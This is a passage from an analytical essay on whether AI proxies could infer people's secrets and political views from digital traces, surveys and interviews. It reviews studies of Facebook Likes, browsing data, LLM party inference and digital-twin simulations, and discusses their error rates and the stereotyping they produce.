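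A flag may also leave the proxy's vote unchanged. Suppose 90% of people with a past like Helen's support easier divorce, compared with 30% of everyone else. Among the 135 people flagged in the example, about 36 of the 40 true cases would support it, as would 28 or 29 of the 95 false alarms. Supporters would then make up 48% of those flagged, so even though the detector had found four-fifths of the secrets, a proxy that votes for the likelier answer would still vote against easier divorce for all 135 people.

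If support among everyone else were 40%, support among flagged people would be 55%, and the proxy would switch to voting in favour. It would then vote correctly for 74 of the 135 flagged people instead of 61. Those 13 extra correct votes are a modest gain for a system that has wrongly attributed a secret relationship to 95 people.

When the estimate is this close to 50%, the proxy should ask its owner. It can ask what she thinks about divorce law without mentioning the suspected relationship. Asking about the relationship itself would insult the 95 and alarm the other 40.

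Signs of a relationship from 1986 would probably be weaker than the flag in the example, which is eight times as common among true cases as among other people. Suppose an annual visit to an old university town is three times as common among true cases. It would raise a 5% probability to about 14%. A second sign of the same strength would raise it to 32%, but only if the two were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because someone who visits her old university town every year is more likely to keep in touch with people she knew there.

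### Secrets that nobody can check

These calculations assume the detector's error rates are known, but researchers can measure those rates only on secrets that somebody has disclosed. The phone and Facebook studies used partners whom people had listed on their profiles, and Gu and colleagues used women who had sought help or had a diagnosis of abuse. People who hide a fact from everyone may be more careful about leaving traces, so a detector that works well on disclosed secrets could work badly on theirs.

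Undisclosed secrets distort the results in two ways. In the example of 1,000 people, 20 of the 950 without a disclosed relationship might have had one but denied it to the researchers. If the detector flagged six of those 20, the researchers would wrongly count the six as false alarms. They would also overlook the detector's failure to flag the other 14. The true number of cases would be 70, of which the detector would have caught 46.

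| | What the researchers measure | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| People with such a past | 50 | 70 |
| Share of them caught | 80% | 66% |
| Share of flagged people who are true cases | 30% | 34% |

The detector's flags would be correct slightly more often than they appeared to be, but it would miss many more people than it appeared to. It would catch only 30% of the 20 people who kept their secret best. The researchers could not discover any of this from their own data.

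Survey researchers can better estimate how common a secret is by using a technique called randomised response. Each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands on heads, and answers truthfully if it lands on tails. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" was due to the coin, so people have less reason to lie. If 52.5% of a large group say "yes", about 5% have the secret, because half would have said "yes" regardless and 5% of the other half adds 2.5 points. But because the technique protects individuals, it can't show whether a detector was right about any of them.

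Researchers can test on invented people without anyone having to disclose a secret, because they write the profiles and already know the answers. Staab and colleagues did this for chatbots that try to draw out personal information. They wrote 20 fictional profiles, had GPT-4 play each person with instructions not to reveal their location, age or sex, and had another copy of GPT-4 chat with them and guess those details. Its guesses were right 59.2% of the time over 224 conversations. But the clues all came from a model playing a person, and they may differ from the clues a real person leaves after hiding something for 40 years.

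A more realistic test would store a detector's predictions and wait for people to disclose old secrets, as some do after a divorce, a parent's death or a change in the law. Researchers could then check what the detector had predicted while each secret was still hidden. Gu and colleagues did something similar by running their model on records from before each woman sought help. This method would gradually add better-kept secrets to the evidence, but it would never include people who don't disclose theirs.

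## How well digital traces predict political views

A proxy can sometimes predict its owner's opinion from the opinions of people with similar records, even if her records don't reveal her motives or secrets. Researchers have tried to predict political views this way from Facebook activity, browsing histories and online comments, though most predicted which party people support.

### Facebook Likes

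Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) made the best-known attempt in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. They studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook profiles and their Likes, the clicks by which users endorse things such as bands, brands and politicians. They made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 liked items. They then condensed the columns into 100 numbers per person, which captured the Likes that tended to go together, and used these to train a model to predict facts about people outside its training data.

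For political affiliation, the AUC was 0.85, which means that when shown one Democrat and one Republican, the model could tell which was which 85% of the time. Judging one person at a time is harder. If the model's scores for each side follow bell curves of equal width, its accuracy would be about 79%. Calling everyone liberal would be right about 65% of the time, because about 65% of the people with a recorded political view were liberal.

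The model did much worse at predicting whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21. The AUC was 0.60, which on the same assumption means an accuracy of about 59%. Guessing that all the parents stayed together would be right 56% of the time. Of everything the researchers tried to predict, this was the most like a hidden fact from someone's past, since many of the separations must have happened before the user joined Facebook.

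The model also had fewer examples to learn from, because the researchers had answers about parents from only 766 people, compared with 9,752 for political views. That is probably not the whole explanation, since the samples for smoking, drinking and drug use were not much larger (856 to 1,211 people), yet their AUCs were at least 0.65.

The political result may also overstate the method's accuracy. The researchers took political views from users' profiles, and only about a sixth of the volunteers had listed any. People who list their politics probably also like more political pages than people who don't, which would make their views easier to predict.

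Some Likes, such as those on politicians' posts, are almost statements of opinion, so a proxy that reads them is looking up its owner's politics more than inferring them. In *Parsimonious data*, Kristensen, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2017) used Likes on politicians' public posts to predict how people in a multiparty system intended to vote. They found that a few well-chosen traces worked at least as well as most methods that used much larger datasets.

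### Computers compared with friends and spouses

In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), 86,220 volunteers answered a 100-item personality questionnaire. A computer's predictions from their Facebook Likes had a correlation of 0.56 with their own answers, compared with 0.49 for judgments by Facebook friends who filled in a questionnaire about them. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, only a spouse came close to matching the computer.

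The comparison favored the computer, because it had learned from many other people's questionnaires how Likes relate to the answers, and a friend had no such practice. The questionnaire also didn't ask about what a friend is most likely to know and a computer to miss. The banker's husband might know exactly why she resigned, but that wouldn't improve his score on a test of how outgoing or conscientious she is.

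Youyou and colleagues also found that the computer's personality judgments predicted outcomes such as political attitudes better than people's judgments did. This advantage may have little to do with personality. The computer made its judgments from Likes, and if those included political pages, the personality scores could have contained some political information.

Other studies have had less success in predicting personality. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis that found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40, depending on the trait. Even with a perfect personality score, a proxy could infer little about its owner's position on a specific policy, such as fishing quotas. A more relevant test would compare how well friends, spouses and computers predict someone's answers to policy questions.

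### Browsing histories matched to survey answers

Facebook Likes are public endorsements, but most online activity is more mundane. *Predicting Voting Behavior Using Digital Trace Data* (Bach, Kern and colleagues, 2019) tracked 1,991 Germans, with their consent, for four months around the 2017 federal election. Software on their computers and phones recorded which websites and apps they used and how long they spent on each. The researchers turned these records into 11,999 variables and tried to predict what participants said about their vote in surveys.

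They also tried to predict the answers from demographics such as age, sex, income, education, occupation and region, and then from demographics and tracking data together. Comparing the results shows how much the tracking adds to facts that people could type in themselves. The table gives the AUC for people whose data the researchers set aside for testing.

| Predicted answer | Demographics | Tracking | Both |
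|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided before the election | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Voted at all | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Voted for the AfD (right-wing populist) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Voted for the Greens | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Adding four months of browsing records to demographics barely improved predictions, except for AfD votes. The published rates imply that the test group included 49 AfD voters and 329 people who voted for other parties. The model using only demographics identified 13 of the 49 AfD voters and wrongly flagged 68 of the others. With the browsing records added, it identified 15 and wrongly flagged 39, so the improvement came mainly from fewer false positives.

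Accuracy rose from 73% to 81%, but assuming that nobody voted for the AfD would have been 87% accurate. This comparison is a little harsh, because the researchers chose a cut-off meant to pick out members of a small group, which lowers accuracy. But a proxy that must cast one vote for each owner would be judged against the same baseline.

The tracking data did predict sex, with an AUC of 0.86. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) found that Likes and status updates improved predictions of income over those based on demographics alone. Voting seems to be harder to predict. Bach and colleagues cite earlier research on Twitter, in which programs correctly classified more than 90% of politicians and very active political users but only about 65% of ordinary users.

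In *Predicting political attitudes from web tracking data*, Kirkizh, Ulloa and colleagues (2024) went beyond votes to study views on particular issues. They used three months of browsing by 1,003 Germans, about 19 million page visits, and the same people's answers to 15 survey questions. The questions included whether immigrants take jobs from Germans, whether the government should redistribute income and how far European integration should go.

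The highest typical correlation between predicted and real answers was 0.15, for interest in politics, which isn't itself a political opinion. A correlation of that size accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. The next highest, 0.13 for support for a democratic system, failed a stricter test. For many questions, R² was negative, so the model did worse than always predicting the average answer.

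These results are weak evidence about what a proxy with full access could do, because both German studies discarded most of the meaning in the data. Bach and colleagues counted the time people spent on a site but ignored which articles they read there. Kirkizh and colleagues grouped sites into categories such as shopping, news and travel, so a reader of a left-wing newspaper and a reader of a right-wing one could look identical. They also didn't test whether adding browsing data to demographics improves predictions, since they used demographics only as outcomes to predict.

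### What language models infer from text

A language model can read what people wrote instead of counting their visits. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on American users of two websites. On Debate.org, where people debated set questions, 3,511 users had described themselves as Democrats or Republicans. Reddit users have no such label, so the researchers took about 1,000 users each from a forum for Democrats and one for conservatives, choosing people whose comments other members had generally approved of. They inferred each user's party from the forum and removed the comments made there before running the test.

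The models guessed the party of each text's author and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. Each text was either everything a user had argued in one Debate.org debate or a user's recent comments in one Reddit forum. Performance was measured by macro F1, the average of the two parties' F1 scores. Random guessing would get 0.5, and with groups of nearly equal size, macro F1 is usually close to accuracy. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the better model.

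| What GPT-4o read | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One non-political text | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| A user's non-political texts, combined | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| A user's political texts, combined | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Some of the "non-political" material is arguably political, because the label covers everything outside the politics category. A debate about abortion filed under health, for example, would count as non-political. Religion was the most revealing of these subjects on Debate.org, with a score of 0.74, and the models did worse on sport, music, fashion and films. But they still did well after the researchers removed texts that a separate program had marked as political. Some of the remaining clues were cultural, such as mentions of Tesla or Taylor Swift.

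Combining texts helps because some errors cancel out. If a program is right about 60% of texts and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over 11 texts will be right 75% of the time, and a vote over 23 texts 84%. The Reddit users averaged 23 texts each, counting political ones, and the Debate.org users about six, which probably explains much of the difference between the two sites. The best method ignored most of a user's texts and took a vote among only those the model classified with the most confidence.

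A model's mistakes about the same person tend to be correlated. If a Republican drives a Tesla, loves Taylor Swift and often writes about both, each new comment raises the model's estimate of the probability that she is a Democrat, so reading more makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

GPT-4o's confidence ratings were informative on average. It did no better than chance on the texts it was least sure about and scored above 0.8 on those it was most sure about. This supports Schneier and Sanders's rule about when a proxy should consult its owner, though the rule would not help the Republican with the Tesla.

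Lee and colleagues chose an easy population. Every user was either a declared supporter of one of two parties or an accepted member of a partisan forum, and a proxy would also have to serve people who support neither party. But they used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and a newer model might well pick up more. They compared GPT-4o with older text classifiers rather than with predictions from demographics, so we can't tell from the results how much the comments would improve a prediction based on a user's age, sex and home state.

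*Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, first released in 2023 by the political scientists Roberto Cerina and Raymond Duch, uses language models to replace opinion polls. A language model reads a social media user's account and fills in a kind of survey form on the user's behalf, including demographics and voting preference. A statistical model then corrects for the differences between social media users and the electorate. The resulting state-by-state estimates for the 2020 American presidential election were about as accurate as those of established polling averages.

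A model can estimate the overall vote accurately and still misclassify many individuals. If it mistakes 10% of Democrats for Republicans and 10% of Republicans for Democrats, and the parties are equally large, its estimate of the vote will be exactly right even though it assigns one voter in ten to the wrong party. Cerina and Duch compared the model's readings of individual users with human raters' judgments of the same accounts. The users themselves never confirmed the answers, and neither did the Reddit users whom Staab and colleagues studied.

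### From party to positions and considered opinions

Most of the good results are for party rather than for positions on issues or considered opinions.

| Study | Traces | What the researchers predicted | Kind of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosinski and colleagues | Facebook Likes | Political affiliation listed on a profile | Party or general leaning |
| Kristensen and colleagues | Likes on politicians' posts | Intended vote | Party |
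| Bach and colleagues | Websites and apps | Reported vote | Party |
| Lee and colleagues | Debates and comments | Declared party or partisan forum | Party |
| Kirkizh and colleagues | Categories of website | Answers to survey questions | Mostly positions on issues |

None of the five studies measured people's considered opinions. The only one that dealt mainly with positions on issues had the worst results, but it also used the crudest data, so its results don't show that positions are unpredictable.

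A good guess at someone's party is not worth much to a proxy. In the earlier example, a rule that always gave the position of Ruth's party matched 68 of her 100 answers, and the most common answer matched 59. Suppose the system has to infer her party from her comments and is right 80% of the time, and suppose the two parties disagree on every question. When it picks the wrong party, it will match only 32 of her answers. Its expected accuracy is then

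0.8 × 68% + 0.2 × 32% ≈ 61%,

which is hardly better than knowing nothing about her. Asking Ruth which party she supports would be quicker and would give the full 68%.

Traces would have to help the proxy tell Ruth apart from other supporters of her party. Researchers could test this by repeating Bach and colleagues' comparison with three changes. They would add party to the demographics, have a current language model read the pages and messages instead of counting visits, and predict positions on particular policies. If the traces improved predictions among people who support the same party, they would provide information beyond what researchers could learn by asking which party someone supports.

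A person's party, or their views on one set of issues, may be a poor guide to their other views. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, studied chatbot conversations in which users had expressed a political stance. Users' left-right positions on economic questions had a correlation of only 0.21 to 0.36 with their positions on social ones. Language models scored the stances, and scoring errors would make the correlation look weaker than it is. But many people evidently do combine left-wing and right-wing positions, as Hidalgo assumed when he proposed digital twins.

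The results of America in One Room suggest that relying on party is even riskier for considered opinions. An owner's reading history might show that she had already looked at both sides of a question, in which case the proxy should give her current view more weight, but the studies in the table did not examine this.

### Why behaviour online differs from opinion

Much online behaviour fits more than one political view. Kirkizh and colleagues give the example of a frequent visitor to travel websites, who may be a cosmopolitan who welcomes immigrants or a nationalist who enjoys travelling. Someone on a gambling site may have money to spare or badly need it, and someone browsing job advertisements may be unemployed or just checking what is available. Knowing where the traveller went would help, but a proxy would still have to guess what she thought of the place.

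People rarely state political opinions in conversations with AI assistants, even though they put their concerns into words there. Zu analysed 4.3 million of these conversations from three public collections, using language models to classify what users wrote. Only 3.9% contained anything political, under a definition broad enough to include asking how a welfare benefit works. Among the political messages, 9.4% expressed an opinion or made an argument, while 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, 13.0% asked for help with writing and 11.8% asked the assistant to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document.

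In WildChat, the largest collection, 3.3% of conversations were political and 8.2% of those contained a stance. That is about one conversation in 370. At that rate, a person with 1,000 recorded conversations would have expressed a political view in two or three of them on average, which is very little evidence for a proxy that has to vote on hundreds of bills.

The other requests are easy to misread. A woman who asks an assistant to draft a letter against a rent freeze may oppose the freeze, or she may work for a landlord. A student who asks for the best arguments for abolishing prisons may have an essay due. Zu's classifiers treated requests like these as expressing no position unless the user's own words gave one, and Zu warns against treating such records as ready-made data on attitudes. A proxy should be equally careful, although a model trained to be helpful with incomplete information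 might guess the user's position anyway. The proxy could still use these requests to infer which subjects its owner cares about. If Converse was right, those are subjects on which she probably has a settled view.

The stances that do appear are also an unrepresentative sample of a person's thinking. Zu compared American conversations just before and just after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 presidential election. The share of political conversations that contained a stance jumped by 8.5 percentage points, and the share with emotionally charged language by 6.4 points. No similar jump occurred in other countries. A proxy that learned from such records would draw disproportionately on what its owner said on the days when she was most upset, and Rawls excluded judgments people make when upset from what he called considered judgments.

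These figures may understate how often people express political views in private accounts, because the three collections contain conversations that users had agreed to release or had chosen to share, and people may be franker in private. Selective sharing also greatly raised the rate in the collection of publicly shared links, where 27.8% of political conversations contained a stance, apparently because people share the conversations in which they said something worth reading.

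Social media platforms also influence what ends up in the record. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's (now X's) algorithm chose for users with the most recent posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithm selected posts it predicted users would engage with, and amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. When asked, they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had picked.

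A log of everything that appeared on someone's screen is partly a record of what an algorithm chose to show her. Her clicks and replies are her own, but they show what caught her attention, which may not be what she approves of. A proxy trained on that log might predict that she wants a politician to humiliate the other party, when she would say she wants the two to compromise. Her stated answer isn't necessarily true, since people like to sound reasonable. But it is closer to what she would defend in a discussion with people who disagree, so a proxy should normally give it more weight than her clicks when predicting her considered opinion.

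## Simulations of real people tested against their own answers

Researchers have predicted people's answers to individual questions more successfully when those people first described themselves at length. In a one-to-one simulation, which some researchers call a digital twin, a language model receives one real person's interview or survey answers and is asked to answer new questions as that person would. Two large American projects compared such simulations with the people they represent and reached very different conclusions about how much the personal information helps.

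### Two hours of conversation

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, sex, race, region, education and party. Each spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer, which followed a script and made up its own follow-up questions. The script came from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study, and covered people's life stories, families, work, health, money and politics. The interviewer also asked whether they had ever reached a crossroads where their choice shaped who they became, which might well prompt a banker who became a teacher to explain why.

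Participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on subjects from government spending to religion, and repeated it two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model different kinds of information about each person and had it predict their answers to 150 questions from the survey. The table shows the results from a 2026 revision of the paper, which used Claude Opus 5.5. The last column shows how much of the gap between the baseline and participants' own consistency across the two surveys each method closed.

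| Information about the person | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common answer) | 59.3% | 0% |
| Age, sex, race, ideology and party | 60.4% | 5% |
| A short paragraph they wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 2% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

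The second row matters most for a political proxy, because the model was already given each person's party and ideology. The interview added nine points, so it supplied information that the owner could not have conveyed just by naming her party. But many of the questions were not about politics, and party would not help much with those.

The original 2024 version became known for its 85% score, which is the simulations' accuracy divided by people's consistency in their own answers. Of the two measures applied to Ruth's proxy, this one gives the higher score. The best simulation in the revision scores 92% on it.

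A proxy has to vote on days other than the one when its owner's data was collected. When Park and colleagues scored the combined simulation against the answers people gave two weeks later, its accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7%. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points for the survey-only simulation and 0.9 for the interview-only one. Some of the information in the survey answers was probably true only of that day, such as a passing mood.

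Participants also played five games for real money, such as deciding how to split $5 with a stranger. The extra information didn't improve predictions of their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations were off by an average of 0.27 using demographics and 0.29 using interviews and surveys. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice was off by 0.28. People's sincere descriptions of their values may not show how they act when generosity costs them money. This failure may matter less for a proxy that votes than for one that spends, since a single vote has almost no effect on the voter's finances.

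Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns a stake in it. They designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

### What the interviews supplied

An interview-based simulation might predict people's survey answers well simply because they had already given those answers in the interview. To check, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts and mark which survey answers each person had stated and which a reader could infer with reasonable confidence.

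| Kind of question | Stated in the interview | Stated or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour | 32% | 70% |
| Self-descriptions | 16% | 72% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 2% | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% |
| All 150 questions | 10.5% | 41.4% |

The same model made the predictions and did the marking, so it may have missed clues in both tasks. Still, the interviews clearly revealed much more about people's lives than about their opinions on particular policies. Accordingly, the interview simulations did better than the survey simulations on questions about background and work, but worse on questions about attitudes.

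Some of the inferences were simple. One participant distrusted banks and preferred credit unions, which pointed to low confidence in banks. Other inferences started from an experience. One person had taken a class with free summer tuition and could no longer afford it, and the model treated this as evidence of their view on education spending. A proxy would have to reason about the banker in much the same way.

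The interview simulations were about five points more accurate than the demographic ones on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor implied. Such questions made up 59% of the total, so they account for roughly a third of the interviews' nine-point advantage (0.59 × 5 ≈ 3). The model seems to have inferred something general about each person that helped it predict answers on subjects the interview hadn't covered, though Park and colleagues have not established how.

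They also deleted a random 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of about 24 minutes of conversation. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points, to 67.1%, so a fifth of the interview supplied about three-quarters of its advantage over demographics. In another test, they replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The model therefore relied mainly on what people said and very little on how they said it.

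These results suggest that much of the useful information about a typical person comes up repeatedly in conversation. They don't show that rare biographical facts are unimportant. Suppose each participant mentioned one formative event, once, and knowing about it corrected three of the 150 predictions. Deleting 80% of the transcripts would remove that event for 80% of people, and average accuracy would fall by

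0.8 × 3 / 150 = 1.6 points.

That would be most of the observed loss. If only one person in 20 had such an event, the loss would be 0.08 points, too small to notice in the average, even though those people's proxies would each get three more answers wrong. A better test would delete only the answer about a crossroads, then check which people's predictions got worse and on which questions.

Even the full transcripts lacked whatever people chose not to say. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent process warned them that other academics might use their data and that complete anonymity would be hard to achieve. Someone like Helen, who had told nobody about a relationship in 1986, would probably not have mentioned it. Shortening the transcripts therefore shows only the effect of removing information people were willing to disclose, not what their secrets would have added.

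### The Columbia mega-study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported much weaker results from a Columbia-led project. The project used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. More than half the questions measured personality, and the others covered demographics, reasoning ability, economic preferences, common errors of judgment and willingness to pay for products.

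The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as politics, privacy and hiring by algorithm, and 1,784 took part. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions in each person's place. The researchers had specified 164 outcomes in advance across the studies, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article.

They defined accuracy by distance on the answer scale:

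accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the two answers) / (length of the scale).

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All their answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

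The demographic facts included party and ideology. Adding hundreds of other answers improved accuracy by 0.002, which was not statistically significant. The added answers did help the model rank people, but the correlation was still only 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between them.

Correlations were lower for political outcomes than for others. They were also lower where one answer was more socially acceptable, because twins tended to give that answer. On some policies, twins' views differed from their human counterparts' views in one direction. For example, twins were more willing to pay taxes to improve health care for everyone and more favourable to government regulation of fees and surcharges. As with the fuel tax, a shift like this can change how a proxy votes without lowering the correlation.

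Twins were less accurate for people with strong political views than for moderates. The scoring may explain part of this, because twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A twin that answers 4 on a seven-point scale loses no accuracy if the person it simulates is a moderate who also answers 4, but its accuracy score falls by half a point if that person answers 1 or 7.

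Park and colleagues, who counted exact matches, found a smaller problem. The accuracy of their combined simulation differed by 5.2 points between the ideological groups it predicted best and worst, the same as the gap in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. When the simulation used only demographics, the difference was 7.9 points. Strong views therefore do not necessarily make a person's proxy less accurate, at least on familiar survey questions.

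### Why the two projects disagree

The best explanation is how closely the personal information was related to the test questions. Park and colleagues had asked people directly about their politics. Their survey simulations also had access to answers on neighbouring subjects. For example, when predicting someone's view of sex before marriage, the model had that person's answer to a related question about teenagers.

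The researchers compared 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions and dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions. Including those 27 would have raised the interview simulations' accuracy by three points. Keeping questions that were merely related seems fair, since a real proxy could also ask its owner about related subjects.

In the Columbia studies, the model had to predict opinions about hiring algorithms from personality tests and product prices. Peng and colleagues checked whether a different method could do better with the same information. They trained a conventional statistical model on other participants' answers for each outcome, which the twins didn't have. Even when trained on 650 people, the correlation between its predictions and participants' actual answers stayed below 0.29.

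A similar conventional model reached 72.6% accuracy on the General Social Survey, almost the same as Claude's 72.8%. The personal data in that project contained more information about the answers, and both kinds of model could use it.

A German study, *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), supports this explanation. It used 949 questions from the Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed German households since 1984. Kinzinger and Hartmann withheld 183 questions at random and gave three open models up to 766 other answers from each of 500 people. The best correlation across people was 0.59, three times the Columbia figure, and the best accuracy was 78.8%, with partial credit for near misses.

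Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German answers were more informative about individuals. But they split one long questionnaire at random, so many withheld questions would have been closely related to answers the model could see. Even after they removed near-duplicates, the model could still have had dozens of answers about housing to help it predict one about someone's home. Only seven of the 183 withheld questions (3.8%) concerned attitudes, values and personality, so the results provide very little evidence about politics.

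The choice of measure also affects how the Columbia results look. Poor predictions can get high distance scores. If people's answers are spread evenly over a seven-point scale, always predicting 4 scores 0.71, although it matches only one person in seven. That leaves only the range from 0.71 to 1 for better predictions, so real improvements look tiny. This can't explain the low correlations, however. The usual comparison with the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' paper can't explain them either, because Park and colleagues calculated their correlations across each person's questions. A simulation can score well on that measure by predicting which statements nearly everyone agrees or disagrees with.

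Newer models account for little of the disagreement. Park and colleagues ran the same tests with GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5:

| Information about the person | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

The newer model was about four points better in every row, including the one with almost no personal information. The advantage of interviews and surveys over demographics hardly changed, rising from 12.1 points to 12.4. So Claude was better at answering the survey for people in general, but not noticeably better at using their self-reports. Peng and colleagues tried several other models and settings, including Gemini 3 Pro, and never got a correlation above 0.232.

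The novelty of the tasks probably matters more than the model. Researchers have published General Social Survey results for decades, so language models have had many chances to learn which answers tend to occur together. The Columbia project included new experiments. Its digital twins showed the usual tendency to stick with the preselected option in a well-known experiment, but not in a newly designed one.

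Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) found a similar pattern in polling. They wrote their report, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, for Verasight, a polling firm that sells surveys of real people and therefore benefits if simulations fail. Their most elaborate test simulated 1,000 Americans and compared the totals with real polls. The simulation came within 2.1 points on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on voting for Congress, both heavily polled topics. It missed by 11.0 points on a federal budget trade-off and by 12.8 points on how much people had heard about American strikes in Venezuela.

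Those simulated Americans were composites of census data and estimated attitudes, so that test can't show whether a simulation matches a particular person. Verasight's first experiment tested this using the demographics and party of 1,500 real respondents. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, wrongly predicted that about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump would approve of him. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues added voting records and each person's view of tariffs, and switched to GPT-5. Predictions improved on some questions and got worse on others.

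The designers of a political proxy could ask its owner about politics, as Park and colleagues did, but the proxy would often vote on measures nobody had polled, which are more like the new tasks at Columbia. The 73% accuracy figure is a plausible guide for familiar questions, such as whether the government should spend more on schools, but it is probably too high for an amendment about how to finance school buildings.

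### Stereotypes and exaggerated consistency

Equally accurate simulations can make different errors. A common error is to make a person too typical of their group. The Columbia twins were built from more than 500 of each person's answers, but their responses still mostly reflected the person's age, party and background. They were closer to the responses of twins built from demographics alone (an average distance of 0.13 of the scale) than to the real person's (0.25).

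Simulations were less generic when they were built from richer and more relevant self-reports. Park and colleagues compared each simulation with a generic one given no information about the person. Simulations built from demographics matched the generic one on 75% of questions and the real person on 61%. Those built from interviews and surveys matched the generic one on 64% and the person on 73%. They agreed with the real person only 3.6 points more often than with the demographic stereotype.

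The simulations still made people's opinions too consistent with their ideology. The researchers correlated each attitude with where people placed themselves between liberal and conservative, then averaged the correlations, ignoring their direction. The average was 0.26 for real people, 0.57 for demographic simulations and 0.38 for simulations with interviews and surveys. Correlations of these sizes mean that ideology accounts for about 7%, 32% and 14% of the differences in answers, respectively.

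Suppose a conservative supports stricter gun permits, perhaps because of a family experience. A simulation that exaggerates how consistently conservative she is will tend to predict that she opposes them. Such simulations would work worst for the people Hidalgo had in mind, whose views don't fit one party's programme. A legislature of such proxies would also look more ideologically divided than the citizens it represented.

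The error could be larger for considered opinions, because discussion can move people away from their party's usual positions, as it did in America in One Room. Neither project tested this, because participants answered the questions without briefing or discussion.

Telling every proxy to be more moderate could help Park and colleagues' simulations but would make Verasight's composite simulation worse. Its Democrats were not left-leaning enough and its Republicans were not right-leaning enough, with average errors of 13.8 and 11.7 points. One possible reason is that the researchers estimated each agent's party, ideology and past vote with separate models, which could produce agents with unlikely combinations of views.

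Extra training was more promising. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the test questions. It reached 75.2% accuracy and reduced the exaggerated consistency further than Claude did. When demographics replaced the interviews and surveys in training, accuracy was only 62.2%. But this training requires other people's answers to the test questions, so for a new bill, someone would first have to survey other citizens about it.

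### Self-reports and private records

Almost all the personal information in these projects came from asking people. Even the German data, which Kinzinger and Hartmann compare to the customer records companies build through loyalty schemes, came from survey answers. Someone who reports her income and housing in a questionnaire has already chosen the relevant facts and put them into words, whereas a proxy working from her bank statement would have to do both itself.

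The voting records that Verasight added were a genuine digital trace, but Morris and colleagues introduced them together with the tariff question and other changes, so their separate effect is unclear. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), by Omar Shaikh and colleagues, is closer to a proxy that reads private data. Park and colleagues cite it as evidence that a model with a record of someone's everyday computer use, collected with their consent, can predict their later behaviour with well-calibrated confidence. That is encouraging for a proxy meant to ask the person when it is unsure, though predicting behaviour is a different task from predicting a view on rent control.

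Interviews have a large advantage over private records because the interviewer can ask about politics directly. The script used by Park and colleagues set aside about five minutes for political views and two more for recent changes in them. Only about one in 370 chatbot conversations in WildChat contained a political stance, so a person could tell a proxy more about her politics in those seven minutes than it would find in hundreds of her past conversations.

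Private records could still help in other ways. They stay up to date as an interview ages, and they may contain things their owner has forgotten, such as the banker's email to her sister. But the interviews already covered the facts of people's lives much better than their political attitudes, and records of purchases, travel and appointments would mostly add more such facts. Emails and messages seem more likely to add information about those attitudes.

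How the proxy stores this material could also matter. In the German study, all three models were more accurate with people's original answers than with a written summary of them, by up to 9.8 points when they had all the data. One woman chose the lowest of six levels of agreement with a statement about getting annoyed, and her summary said simply that she does not get annoyed. A proxy that condensed ten years of correspondence into a short profile could lose doubts and qualifications in the same way. This loss is not inevitable, since summaries reduced accuracy very little in the two American projects.

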